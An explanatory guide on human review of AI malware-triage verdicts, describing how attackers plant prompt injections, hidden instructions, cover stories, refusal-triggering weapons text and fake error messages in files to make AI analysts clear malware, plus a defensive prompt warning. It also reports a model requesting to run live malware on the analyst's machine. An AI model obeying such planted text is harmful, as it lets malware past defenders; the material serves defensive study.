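# Human Review of AI Security Analysis That Attackers May Have Manipulated

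## AI security analysts and the people who review them

An AI security analyst is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that examines suspicious files, program code or security alerts and reports a conclusion, such as "this file is malicious" or "this alert is a false alarm". A human reviewer should check that conclusion before anyone acts on it. Like any classifier, the AI analyst makes mistakes, but attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately because they write much of the material it reads.

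Most of this work happens in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks. *The Augmented Analyst* (Hubbard, 2026) lists what every such centre does: collect data, detect threats in it, triage the alerts, investigate the ones that matter and respond to the real ones. An alert is an automatic notice that some activity has matched a detection rule. Triage is a quick first sort to find the cases that need deeper analysis. Very few alerts turn out to be real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, were linked to a true attack.

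That ratio explains much of the appeal of automation. Google sells an agent that investigates an alert in about a minute and returns a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level and an explanation. It has handled more than 5 million alerts, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*. Microsoft has built Project Ire, a system that analyses files, for use in its Defender security products. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools (a broader class than AI analysts), but only 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. Crowley sees a risk in that gap of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge".

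### Reading a program and running it

A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into machine instructions, discarding most of the names and comments. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does without that source code. A decompiler helps by turning the instructions into a readable reconstruction of the source code. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of language models in reverse engineering, call decompiled code notoriously imprecise, with wrong data types, tangled jumps and placeholder names such as "var1". Two decompilers can produce different text from the same file. *Multi-View Decompilation for LLM-Based Malware Classification* (2026) points out that most AI pipelines still use a single decompiler and often treat its output as the program itself.

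Static analysis means reading a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running it, normally on an isolated machine, and recording what it does. Static analysis can in principle cover the whole program, but it is slow. In *Malware analysis assisted by AI with R2AI*, Apvrille and Nakov (2025) say that fully understanding one malware sample takes one to ten days. Dynamic analysis can show within minutes which server a program contacts, but it covers only the parts of the program that happened to run.

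Static and dynamic analysis both have blind spots that malware authors know well. Packing, which compresses or encrypts a program until it runs, hides code from static analysis. Some malware evades dynamic analysis by checking whether it is in a test environment or by waiting, so the analysis records nothing suspicious. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) describes a triage system that monitors each program for 60 seconds. The system marks a missing runtime record as unavailable and does not count the gap as evidence that the program is harmless, a rule worth adopting elsewhere.

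### One file, from arrival to verdict

Sava, Küchler and colleagues, researchers at Fraunhofer AISEC and Google, built a workflow for handling Windows programs of unknown origin. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) describes the workflow in enough detail to follow a file through it.

Ordinary software does the first step without a language model. It decompiles the file and extracts metadata: headers, timestamps, embedded resources, and the list of imported functions, which the program borrows from Windows or other libraries. Many systems also extract strings, the readable text inside a file, such as web addresses, commands and error messages. The model normally works from this extracted text. In the tool that Apvrille and Nakov studied, the model never receives the file itself.

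Next comes a choice of what to read. The programs in the study had a median of about 300 functions, and the largest had 49,519, far too many for a model to read at reasonable cost. A fixed formula therefore scores each function:

score = 0.25 P + 0.50 B + 0.25 C

P measures how prominent the function is as a caller of other functions. C measures its length. B is 1 if the function uses an imported function and either calls nothing inside the program or has no callers there. Otherwise, B is 0. The top tenth of functions go forward, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 75.

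The language model then reads those functions one at a time. For each one, it writes a summary, a suspicion score between 0 and 1, a list of capabilities and the strongest innocent explanations. An agent, which is the same model with some freedom to choose its next step, may open as many as 30 more functions by following calls through the program. All the notes go into a dossier.

In a final pass, the AI reads the dossier, without being able to open any more code, and returns one of three verdicts. "Benign" clears the file, "malicious" flags it, and "suspicious" sends it on for deeper analysis. The AI also gives a confidence level, the functions that support the verdict, a short rationale and a recommended next step. If there is a reviewer, they accept the verdict, reject it or escalate the file to someone with more time or skill.

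In the tests by Sava and colleagues, the agent's extra reading mostly cleared up false alarms. It did not consistently recover malware that the first selection of functions had missed, because a file whose selected functions all look harmless gives the agent nothing suspicious to investigate. Their highest-scoring model read about 40 functions per file, out of a mean of roughly 1,000. Anyone reviewing a benign verdict from such a system should find out how much of the code the model read, and which parts, before weighing its reasons.

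### Who wrote what the model reads

Each kind of material in this workflow has an author, and often the author is the attacker.

| What the model reads | Who decides what is in it |
|---|---|
| Product name, version, timestamps and similar metadata | The file's author, at almost no cost |
| Strings | The file's author, whether or not the program ever uses them |
| Imported functions | The file's author, within limits, since a working program has to get its functions from somewhere |
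| Decompiled code | The file's author chose the instructions; the decompiler produced the text |
| Record of a test run | The monitoring tool writes the record; the file's author decides how the program behaves during the run |
| Reputation and prevalence records | Outside parties, mostly beyond the author's reach |
| The model's own notes | The model, working from everything above |

Alerts also mix details an intruder chooses, such as the commands in a log or the wording of a phishing email, with outside records the intruder has much less influence over. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes an agent that uses both. It interprets the command lines in an alert, looks up file fingerprints and web domains in threat databases, and checks when an item first appeared on the customer's network.

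The model's own notes are the easiest to misjudge. They are analysis, but an attacker's false statement in the file can pass into a summary, then into the dossier, and then into the rationale. By the time a reviewer sees it, nothing shows that it came from the attacker.

A language model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text and, unlike a database, does not keep commands apart from data. A sentence inside a suspicious file can therefore work as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the problem may never have a complete fix. Developers can make such attacks harder, as in the system built by Choi, where the prompts mark all text from the file as untrusted and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. David C considers such marking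 useful for reducing the risk but warns against any product that promises to stop prompt injection. Attackers can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) showed in *ALIBI* that a false but coherent innocent explanation planted in a file can lead a model to the wrong verdict through well-structured reasoning.

### Ordinary errors

An ordinary error is a wrong conclusion that nobody caused on purpose, and AI analysts make many of them. Sava and colleagues compared eight models on 600 test files, half of them malware. The highest-scoring model flagged 65% of the malware, escalated another 12%, and cleared the remaining 23% as benign. It correctly cleared 94% of the harmless files.

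Real queues contain far less malware than that test did. At the same rates, if 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, the model would flag or escalate 77 of them along with about 620 harmless files, and clear the other 23 along with about 9,280 harmless ones. Someone spot-checking the cleared files would open around 400 for each miss. These rates probably overstate the model's accuracy, since the researchers left out files on which antivirus engines disagreed. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* reports that the company tried its own system on nearly 4,000 files that none of its other automated tools could classify. Of the files the system called malicious, 89% were, but it found only about a quarter of the malware. It had found 83% on an easier set of Windows drivers.

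Labels also mean different things from different models, so a reviewer learns very little from the word "suspicious" without knowing which model produced it. In the 600-file test, 87.5% of the files that Gemini 3.5 Flash called suspicious were malware. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figure was 44.3%, lower than the share of malware in the whole test set.

Many ordinary errors leave signs that a reviewer can see. *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, a 2026 account of an AI companion at work in a security operations centre, describes an alert that fired because a computer had contacted a harmless service that reports a machine's public address. Some data-stealing malware also uses that service, and the alert's reference section linked to one example as documentation. The companion's draft named that malware as though it were on the computer, while also stating that no matching activity had been found there.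 The analyst closed the ticket as benign. The companion and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, and the paper counts this one as the only clear error and the other six as judgement calls. In another case, from Apvrille and Nakov, a model asked to open a debugging session that would have run live malware on the analyst's own machine. The tool required approval for each command, and the user refused.

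### Corrupted conclusions

A corrupted conclusion is one that an attacker has deliberately made wrong or weaker. It may be worded exactly like an ordinary error, but it is harder to review, mainly because the attacker can influence where it occurs and how well it holds up under questioning.

An AI analyst's ordinary errors follow patterns that a reviewer can learn. In the 600-file test, the highest-scoring model flagged 78% of the malware among the smallest fifth of files and 33% among the largest. Files inside packers or installers made up 31% of the test set but 44% of the missed malware. A sensible reviewer therefore spends extra time on large files and wrapped files. But an attacker who can steer the model can cause an error on whichever file they need to get through, even a small, unwrapped one that the model would usually get right. A good average record offers little reassurance against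 such attacks, because it comes mostly from files whose authors were not trying to fool that model.

Reviewers catch many ordinary errors because the AI's explanation is incoherent, but an attacker can supply a coherent one. Automatic checks offer only limited help. Project Ire logs how it reached each conclusion, and a validator tool compares the claims in the final report with that log. In one test, the validator caught an unsupported claim that a function was there to resist debugging. This check guards against claims the model invents, but a false statement copied faithfully from the file would still match the log. Asking the same model to check its work also has limits. Choi notes that errors may be correlated when both passes see the same evidence. A plausible rationale also does not prove that the model reached its verdict for the reasons given.

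Attackers usually want a verdict of "benign". Wrongly clearing a malicious file is more harmful than wrongly flagging a harmless one, because a cleared file leaves the queue, whereas a harmless file sent for deeper analysis only wastes some time before the error is corrected. People are also least likely to check benign verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports that Microsoft's phishing triage product resolved the emails it judged non-malicious so that analysts would not spend time on them. Google's agent ends its investigation early when it rates an alert as low risk. Both choices make sense for ordinary errors when harmless cases vastly outnumber the rest, but when an attacker can influence the verdict, they remove human review where it is most needed.

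Reviewers often cannot tell whether an error is an ordinary mistake or the result of an attacker's manipulation, but they don't need to know this before rejecting a verdict. They need evidence that the verdict is wrong or that its support is too weak.

### The reviewer's own errors

Reviewers also make mistakes, and psychologists described one cause, automation bias, long before language models existed. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring decisions, quotes the standard definition, which divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong advice from the system, such as deleting a harmless program because the AI analyst called it malware. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. *Automation bias in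 electronic prescribing* found both kinds among people prescribing drugs with computer support. A corrupted "benign" verdict can lead a reviewer to make an omission error, which the reviewer may never notice.

The remedy is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. Blanket suspicion would avoid the risk but also lose the AI's help. The same AI analyst may deserve a good deal of trust on a routine file and very little on one containing strings that provide innocent explanations for everything suspicious about it.

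Reviewers need several skills that build on one another. They need to recognise the ways attackers corrupt an analysis, and to form and test explanations of a program's behaviour as expert reverse engineers do. They then need to keep using their own judgement when the AI's answer arrives early and sounds sure, and to notice when an attacker has influenced the AI itself. Next, they need to check the conclusion against evidence the attacker does not control, and decide how much trust the AI's past performance on this kind of case justifies. No centre has time to do all of this for every file, so someone also has to choose which cases get a full review.

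## Recognising the ways attackers corrupt an AI analysis

An attack on an AI analyst can produce a benign verdict on a malicious file, a verdict milder or less confident than the evidence warrants, a refusal to analyse the file, or an analysis that ended before reaching the harmful part. The reviewer sees the result long before knowing which technique caused it, and the same technique can produce different results in different models.

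Most of the public evidence from real attacks is of attempts to manipulate AI analysis. Researchers find malware containing text that serves only to influence an AI reader, and they infer from the text what the attacker wanted. Only a few have tested whether the text works.

### Instructions to report a file as harmless

An attacker can hide malware from an AI analyst by including an instruction to report the program as harmless. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an early example, a Windows program its author named Skynet. An anonymous user uploaded it in early June 2025 to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. The program contained an instruction for any AI reading it to forget its earlier instructions and answer that it had found no malware. The researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction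 and continued the analysis. The program printed the data it had collected to the screen instead of sending it anywhere, so it seemed unfinished and may have been an experiment.

Talos, the threat-research group of the networking company Cisco, published a broader survey in October 2026. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) traces these techniques through 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The oldest family, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The script begins with a comment, a note that the computer skips when it runs the program. This comment discourages AI tools from analysing the script and describes it as harmless arithmetic, which appears nowhere in the code. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four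 attackers.

In the Talos tests, the best techniques moved the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Adding a comment to a script takes almost no effort, and an attacker who sends out many files needs only some of them to get through, so this rate can be useful even though it would be poor for most kinds of attack. Because the techniques work only some of the time, a single failed run is weak evidence that a technique will fail next time. Check Point's two models resisted one clumsy attempt, which is encouraging but far from enough to show that such models are safe.

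Fetterman points out that an instruction of this kind has to be in plain text for the model to read it, so defenders can always detect it. Copied comments are especially easy to search for. But defenders have to search the file's raw contents, because a person viewing the file on a screen may see nothing unusual.

### Text that the reviewer cannot see

The clearest evidence of this problem comes from AI agent skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an AI agent loads to learn a task. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) draws on an analysis of 35,878 skills, of which 6,637 were malicious. About 62% of the malicious skills contained no malicious code, because the harmful part was an instruction to the agent in ordinary language.

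Most of these skills hid nothing, and anyone who read the files could have found the instruction. In 90 of them (1.4%), the author had concealed it:

| Where the instruction was | Skills | Why a reviewer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| After 78 to 825 blank lines | 56 | The file appears to end much earlier |
| In an HTML comment | 28 | GitHub and many other sites do not display such comments |
| In or among invisible characters | 6 | Most editors and browsers show nothing there, or show ordinary text |

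VirusTotal regards these counts as lower bounds. The hidden instructions mostly target the agent of whoever installs the skill, so they are not strictly attacks on an AI analyst. But the same methods would work in any text file that a person checks on screen and a model reads in full.

One skill targeted both the agent and automated reviewers. It was presented as a read-only tool for finding hidden characters in an agent's memory files, but it contained 888 hidden characters that encoded an instruction to the agent. Its last line, in plain view, contained a claim that an outside firm had audited the skill and a request that automated reviewers override any warnings and mark the file as safe. VirusTotal does not report testing whether any scanner obeyed.

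A reviewer should open the raw file instead of the formatted page and scroll to the end. Software should remove invisible characters and collapse long runs of blank lines before anyone searches the text or passes it to a model. Otherwise, invisible characters between words can prevent a rule from finding a suspicious phrase.

### A false account of what the program does

A corrupted analysis can also misdescribe what the program does, which is worse than a wrong label because the reviewer may rely on the description to judge the label. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, Crawford, Phillips and McClure tested this on an AI agent connected to Ghidra, a widely used decompiler. They wrote four small programs, each containing text meant to make the agent describe a different program. One created a certain file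 if it did not already exist, but the agent reported that the program added two numbers.

All four attacks worked on Qwen3-8B, the small open model that the researchers had used to develop them, and they worked unchanged on the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The larger model ran an extra tool that listed the text each program prints, and the list included text from the real program, but the model still gave the false description. In one case it attributed that text to reused older code. A reviewer who compared the list with the description would have had good reason to reject the report.

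These were toy programs, and the study did not cover real malware or commercial models. The paper also claims that a human analyst would easily recognise the long, unnecessary text in the code as suspicious. That seems likely, but no human analysts took part in the study, and a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary would not see the text.

### Cover stories and the ALIBI experiment

In the ALIBI experiment, published in September 2026, Choi and colleagues planted an innocent explanation, or cover story, in known malware and measured the effect on the verdicts.

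They began with 50 malicious Windows programs from MalwareBazaar, a public malware collection. To each one they added a small block of text that never runs and matching metadata, which presented the program as part of a legitimate security product. They didn't change the program's instructions or imported functions, so all the suspicious evidence stayed visible. But real security products also capture screens, watch other programs and start automatically with the computer, so each of those behaviours could be explained as innocent.

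A language model then read each file's extracted text once and returned a verdict (benign, unknown, suspicious or malicious), a confidence value between 0 and 1, and a short explanation. Before the attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 35 of the 50 files as malicious. The researchers used only those 35 in the remaining Windows tests, because counting files that Gemini had already missed would have made the attack look stronger than it was.

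With the cover story added, Gemini called 30 of the 35 files benign. Inserting direct instructions to override the model's task, an older approach, changed none of its verdicts on the same files to benign. Many teams might test an AI analyst with such instructions, and Gemini would have passed that test despite failing on most of the files that carried a cover story.

The story is more effective when it fits the evidence. In a simpler version of the experiment, a general claim that the file was an academic sample changed the verdict to benign for 40.0% of the files. The security-product story, which explained the suspicious features one by one, did so for 82.9%. The effect was weaker on a separate set of 40 Linux files, where Gemini called 16 benign. Much of that malware was built to take over small internet-connected devices, and a story about a security product explained its features less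 well. A reviewer should therefore be more wary of a detailed explanation that fits the evidence than of a vague reassurance, even though people usually find the detailed explanation more convincing.

The change also affected conventional antivirus software. Windows Defender had detected 39 of the 50 original Windows files, but it missed 10 of those after the change because adding the story altered file features that its rules match. A clean antivirus result is therefore weaker support for the AI's benign verdict than it appears, since a single change to the file can affect both.

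### Milder verdicts and lower confidence

Choi and colleagues ran the same attack on two other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Neither called a single file benign. To capture the smaller effects, the researchers used two success rates:

strict rate = files that went from malicious to benign ÷ files that were malicious before the attack

soft rate = files that went from malicious to any other verdict ÷ files that were malicious before the attack

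A file that drops from malicious to suspicious counts towards the soft rate only. The results for the 35 Windows files were as follows.

| Model | Strict rate | Soft rate | Confidence where the verdict stayed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.7% | 88.6% | Unchanged (4 files) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0% | 71.4% | Down by 0.074 (10 files) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 42.9% | Down by 0.019 (20 files) |

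Anyone who looked only at the strict rate would conclude that two of the three models were immune. Whether the milder verdicts matter depends on how the security centre handles those files. If a "suspicious" verdict sends a file to deeper analysis, as in the previous section's workflow, the attack has probably only delayed detection. But analysts usually work through the malicious files first, so in a centre that rarely reaches the end of its queue, a suspicious verdict can be nearly as useful to the attacker as a benign one.

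The soft rates for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 may overstate the attack's effect, because the researchers used Gemini's verdicts as the starting point for all three models. If GPT-5.5 Pro would have called a file suspicious without any attack, the file still counts as a success for the attack. This was not rare, as the paper's confidence results include nine files that GPT-5.5 Pro called suspicious both before and after the attack. The 71.4% is best read as an upper limit on downgrades, and the true figure may be a good deal lower. The strict rates do not have this problem, because neither model called any file benign.

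The model's confidence also fell in files whose label had not changed, so a log that records only verdicts would miss the effect. The drops were small, and the model's self-reported confidence is an uncertain measure. They would matter mainly where a centre uses a cut-off, for example by automatically isolating a computer only above a certain confidence. A reviewer looking at one attacked file could not notice the drop, because there is no earlier value to compare it with.

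Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the three, and its explanations suggest why. When it kept the malicious verdict, it flagged the story itself as suspicious because legitimate products rarely carry text that excuses their behaviour to reverse engineers. It also compared the program's imported functions with those the claimed product would need, and a human reviewer can make both checks.

### Telling the model to distrust the file

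An obvious defence is to warn the model. Choi and colleagues tried this by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro in a prompt that an attacker may control the strings, section names and metadata in a file, and that the model must verify any claim in a file about the file itself. The prompt did not mention cover stories. The researchers ran the model with and without the warning on the same 35 files.

Without the warning, 29 files (82.9%) were judged benign, one fewer than in the main experiment. With the warning, that number fell to 15 (42.9%), and the soft rate fell from 88.6% to 62.9%. The warning changed 14 verdicts from benign to non-benign and none from non-benign to benign, so the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

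A warning like this takes little effort to add, so there is little reason to leave it out. But a vendor's assurance that its model "treats file contents as untrusted" should give a reviewer little comfort, since a model with that instruction still cleared more than four in ten of these malicious files. The paper recommends having ordinary software check each claim first and label it for the model as verified, unverified or contradicted. This proposal is sensible, but the researchers did not build or test it.

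The experiment has other limits. Fifty Windows files and 40 Linux files are enough to reveal an effect this large, but not to estimate how often it would occur across malware in general. Newer models have replaced all three that the researchers tested, and may do better. On the other hand, the researchers fixed their story in advance and made one attempt per file, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting the story until it worked. The models saw only static evidence, and running the files might have exposed many of them. The results show how often a model accepts a cover story, but no human reviewers took part, so whether a person who reads the model's explanation would accept it too is a question for separate experiments.

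### Refusals

AI developers train their models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building weapons. Some attackers now put such a request into their malware, hoping that a model analysing the malware will decline to continue and never reach the malicious code.

One example is the Hades campaign of June 2026, which targeted the software supply chain, the shared packages of code that programmers build into their own products. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes what appears to be spyware from this campaign, which puts a long comment containing fake system instructions and text about nuclear and biological weapons before the working code. The security company ESET, apparently also describing Hades, says researchers found a second approach in the same campaign, a direct instruction to ignore the malicious code and report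 the package as clean. The attackers apparently wanted the first approach to make an AI refuse the analysis and the second to make it wrongly report that the package was safe. ESET reports no test of whether either approach worked.

ESET found a simpler version in a script that a Russia-aligned group, UAC-0099, used against a target in Ukraine. The script downloads further malware, and the attackers had added a comment asking for help with making a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reported the discovery on 31 August. The evidence again concerns the attackers' intent, and ESET does not say that the comment stopped any AI scanner.

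A refusal is dangerous mostly because of how the surrounding software handles it. A refusal gives no verdict on the file, but a system that raises an alarm only when the model returns the word "malicious" will let the file through as if the model had cleared it. ESET advises organisations to find out what their tools do when a model refuses or cannot finish, and to make a missing answer trigger further checks. The triage system MARS treats missing records of test runs in much the same way.

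A refusal can even help the reviewer find suspicious text. A script that installs software doesn't need to contain a question about nuclear weapons, so finding one there is a strong reason to look closer. It does not prove that the file is malicious, because harmless files can mention weapons too. The reviewer should find the passage that caused the refusal and work out why it is there.

Other defences can also assess the file without reading the comment. Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Markovic that some of these, such as sandboxing (running a program in isolation), may be cheaper and more reliable than complex AI models. ESET sells such defences, but his point is sound for this attack because a comment doesn't affect what a script does when it runs.

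### Analyses that stop early

An attacker can also plant false evidence that something has gone wrong with the analysis itself. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a program for Macs that steals browser data and passwords and gives its operator remote control. SentinelLABS links it with high confidence to activity aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, a lack of memory, a full disk and repeated failures. They are formatted to look like messages from the software that runs an AI analysis. An AI agent that treated them as real might abandon the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

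SentinelLABS did not report testing the messages on any model, so outsiders don't know how well they work. When it published its analysis in June 2026, none of the antivirus engines on VirusTotal detected the file, although Apple had added a rule for it to the Mac's built-in protection. If a security centre had treated a failed AI run as a clean result, a VirusTotal scan would not have corrected the mistake.

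A fake failure looks like an ordinary technical fault to a reviewer, and most people first react to an "out of memory" message by rerunning the job or moving on. A reviewer can tell the difference by checking the logs of the computer that ran the analysis. If that computer had plenty of memory at the time, the message probably came from the file.

Other attacks cause no error message. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and many systems cut off anything beyond a set length. ESET describes a JavaScript package whose main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script began, apparently to use up the model's capacity. The blank lines in the agent skills could have the same effect on a scanner that reads only the start of a file. The model may then return an ordinary benign verdict, which may even be correct for the part it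 read. A reviewer could detect the problem only from a record of how much the model read.

### Warning signs and how to respond

Each sign below is a reason to stop relying on the AI's verdict until a person has looked further, but none proves that a file is malicious. Some of the skills that VirusTotal found with invisible text were demonstrations, including one whose hidden instruction only opened the calculator. A file with none of these signs may still be malicious, because a good cover story may contain no instructions, errors or hidden characters.

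| Warning sign | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused to analyse the file | Text planted to trigger a refusal | Record the file as "not analysed", never as clean. Find the passage that caused the refusal and send the file for analysis by other means. |
| The run aborted, timed out or reported a technical fault | Fake error messages in the file | Record the file as "not analysed", never as clean. Check the analysis system's own logs, and escalate the file if they show no such fault. |
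| The model read only part of the file, or the file contains long stretches of blank or repeated text | Filler that pushes the harmful part out of reach | Limit the verdict to the part the model read. Get the rest analysed before clearing the file. |
| The file contains text addressed to an AI, a scanner or a reviewer | An inserted instruction | Disregard the AI's verdict, even if the model seems to have ignored the text, and have a person examine the file. |
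| The raw file contains text that the formatted page does not show | A hidden instruction | Read the raw file to the end, after making invisible characters visible. |
| The reasons for a benign verdict come from the file's own product name, comments or descriptions | A cover story | Set those claims aside and see what support remains. Confirm the claims from a source outside the file before accepting them. |
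| The description conflicts with the strings or functions listed in the same report, or seems too simple for such a large file | A false account of the program | Open the code or run the program in isolation. Do not accept the model's explanation of the conflict. |
| The verdict is only "suspicious", or confidence is low, although the report lists serious capabilities | A weakened verdict | Set the file's place in the queue by what the program can do, and ignore the label. |

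## How expert reverse engineers form and test hypotheses

A warning sign is a reason to stop relying on the AI analyst's verdict, but it doesn't show what the program does. To find out, someone has to examine the program, and expert reverse engineers are the best people to imitate. They guess what a part of the program does, work out what else would be true if the guess were right, and check whether it is. They rarely read a program from beginning to end.

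*An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (Votipka, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) describes how experts form and test hypotheses in the most usable detail. The researchers interviewed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years of experience, for 70 minutes on average. Each participant reopened a program they had recently analysed and repeated the original steps, usually on a shared screen. Only five worked on malware, and the rest looked for vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. Both groups followed much the same process, which somewhat surprised the researchers. They began with an overview of the program, scanned selected parts of it, and then ran experiments to settle specific questions. They repeated the scans and experiments until they had an answer.

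There is little evidence on how experts work. In *Empirical Studies on Adversarial Reverse Engineering with Students*, Zhang, De Sutter and colleagues (2026) searched the literature systematically and found 31 distinct studies. Thirteen of them included bachelor's or master's students, and the six surveys and interview studies of professionals had between 5 and 24 participants each. Votipka and colleagues warn that a study like theirs cannot show how effective a process is. Experts' success at difficult work is a reasonable argument for copying them, but not proof.

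### Inferring the best explanation

The guess at the start of each cycle comes from abductive reasoning, which means inferring the explanation that would best account for what the analyst has seen. Unlike the conclusion of a valid deduction, that explanation can be false even if the premises are true, so it is only a candidate worth testing.

One participant in the Votipka study was analysing malware and thought that its encryption routine was probably Blowfish, a published cipher. A typical clue to a cipher is a set of fixed numbers. Blowfish's tables start from the digits of pi, and few other programs have a reason to contain them. The reasoning would go like this:

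1. This function uses the numbers published for Blowfish.
2. If the function is Blowfish, those numbers have to be there.
3. So the function is probably Blowfish.

The conclusion that the function is Blowfish could still be wrong, because the malware's author might have altered the cipher or copied in the tables without using them. If it is right, the function should process each block of data in 16 rounds and use four tables of 256 numbers, as the published cipher does. The participant downloaded an open-source version of Blowfish, compared its structure with the malware's code, and ran both on a file of zeros. Matching output would strongly support the conclusion, while different output would mean that the author had modified the cipher or that the function was not Blowfish.

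*Eliciting a Sensemaking Process from Verbal Protocols of Reverse Engineers* (Bryant, Mills and colleagues, 2012) uses what reverse engineers said while working as the basis for an account of how they form and test hypotheses. A later survey, *Toward Improving Binary Program Comprehension via Embodied Immersion* (2024), describes a model in which the analyst forms a hypothesis, looks for evidence for or against it, and uses the result to refine the hypothesis or form the next one.

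A reviewer can put an AI analyst's verdict through the same cycle. "This is a legitimate security product" is an explanation of the evidence, and the reviewer can ask what else should be true if the verdict is right before formally comparing it with rival explanations.

### The overview

In the overview, the analyst tries to work out the program's likely purpose and which parts deserve attention. Fifteen of the 16 participants listed the program's strings and the outside functions it calls. Seven ran the program to see how it normally behaves, and a few looked at metadata or at extra files the program loads. If malware is packed, analysts unpack it first.

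Reverse engineers form their first hypotheses from a string, an imported function or something on the screen, and they usually ask where in the code the program uses it. One participant started a program and saw a message saying that the free version had limited features. He found nowhere to enter an access code, so he guessed that the program checked its licence over the internet. He then searched the code for the text of the message because he expected the licence check to be near it.

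If nothing looks familiar, experts use simple rules. One participant opened the largest functions first. Another avoided any function called from a hundred places, since it was probably an error check added by the compiler.

A reviewer who starts with an overview, as experts do, should finish it with a short list of questions, each tied to a particular place in the code, rather than a verdict. If the AI analyst called a program a harmless updater, one question might be what happens to a file after the program downloads it.

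### Scanning parts of the program

The analyst now skims the chosen functions for beacons, recognisable patterns that suggest what code does without a line-by-line reading. Fifteen participants used function calls as beacons, 15 used strings, 13 used the arrangement of branches and loops, and 11 used constants.

Beacons are more convincing when the code links them. A malware analyst in the study found a function containing the addresses of several well-known websites. The function tried to connect to each address and returned a different value if it succeeded, so the analyst concluded that the malware was checking for an internet connection. The addresses alone would have been weak evidence, since any program can contain a web address.

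At this stage, reverse engineers ask how the program does something, and they can sometimes find out by tracing a path through the code, without an experiment. One participant wanted to know whether a program could read a piece of memory before writing anything to it. He traced the four possible routes through a function. On two, the program wrote to the memory first, and on the other two, the function returned an error value that made the program exit before the read. So the unsafe read could not happen. Reviewers should look for refutations like this one, because it covers every route and doesn't depend on any name or string being accurate.

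### Experiments, and when to run the program

An analyst moves on to experiments after forming a question specific enough to answer definitively, such as what value a variable holds at some point or whether a particular input reaches a particular function. Thirteen of the participants tested hypotheses by running the program under chosen conditions. Twelve used a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and show its memory.

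The reverse engineers typically switched from reading the code to running it when it became too complex to follow in their heads, because a record of a run shows directly whether an instruction executed. They read line by line when their question concerned only a few simple lines or when the program was hard to run, as with the software inside a cheap camera. The researchers saw nobody read more than 50 lines that way.

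Malware analysts often run the program much earlier. For *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis* (2021), Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals at 18 companies. Most began by running the sample or doing limited static analysis, and some later read the code in detail. One reason to run samples early is that malware is often encrypted, and seven participants ran samples to make them decrypt themselves. One analyst said he first runs the sample in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and asks, "Does it look like it's running as you think it should?" If it doesn't, he tries a physical computer in case the malware has detected the simulation. If that fails too, he reads the code.

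The two studies differ mainly in what the run is for. An early run gives the analyst an overview, while a later run tests a hypothesis that came from reading. Reviewers can easily confuse the two kinds of run. If an AI analyst reports that a one-minute run showed nothing suspicious, the run tested a hypothesis only if someone had first worked out what the malware would have done in that minute. Some malware downloads a second program that works only when the first one loads it. One of the analysts pointed out that an automatic system might catch the second program, run it separately and record no activity.

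How closely an analyst examines malware also depends on what they have to deliver. One participant mainly needed file fingerprints and network addresses to block, which can take very little analysis. Seven others studied the methods attackers used across several pieces of malware, which required much closer analysis. A reviewer should likewise decide what question the verdict has to answer before choosing how closely to look.

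### What experts leave unread

In *RE-Mind*, Mantovani, Aonzo and colleagues measured how people move through code. They recorded 72 people for a total of 272 hours. Each person solved two small puzzles by finding an input that would make a program print a success message. The two programs contained 155 basic blocks in total, which are short runs of instructions that the computer normally executes from start to finish. The screen blurred every block except the one under the mouse, so the researchers knew which block each person was reading. Participants had no decompiler and could not run the programs.

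| Measure | Experts (33) | Novices (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for both programs | 92 minutes | 340 minutes |
| Blocks never opened (median) | 24 | 6 |
| Blocks dismissed after a single look of under two seconds | 22% | 7% |
| Block visits, counting repeats (average) | 1,368 | 4,326 |
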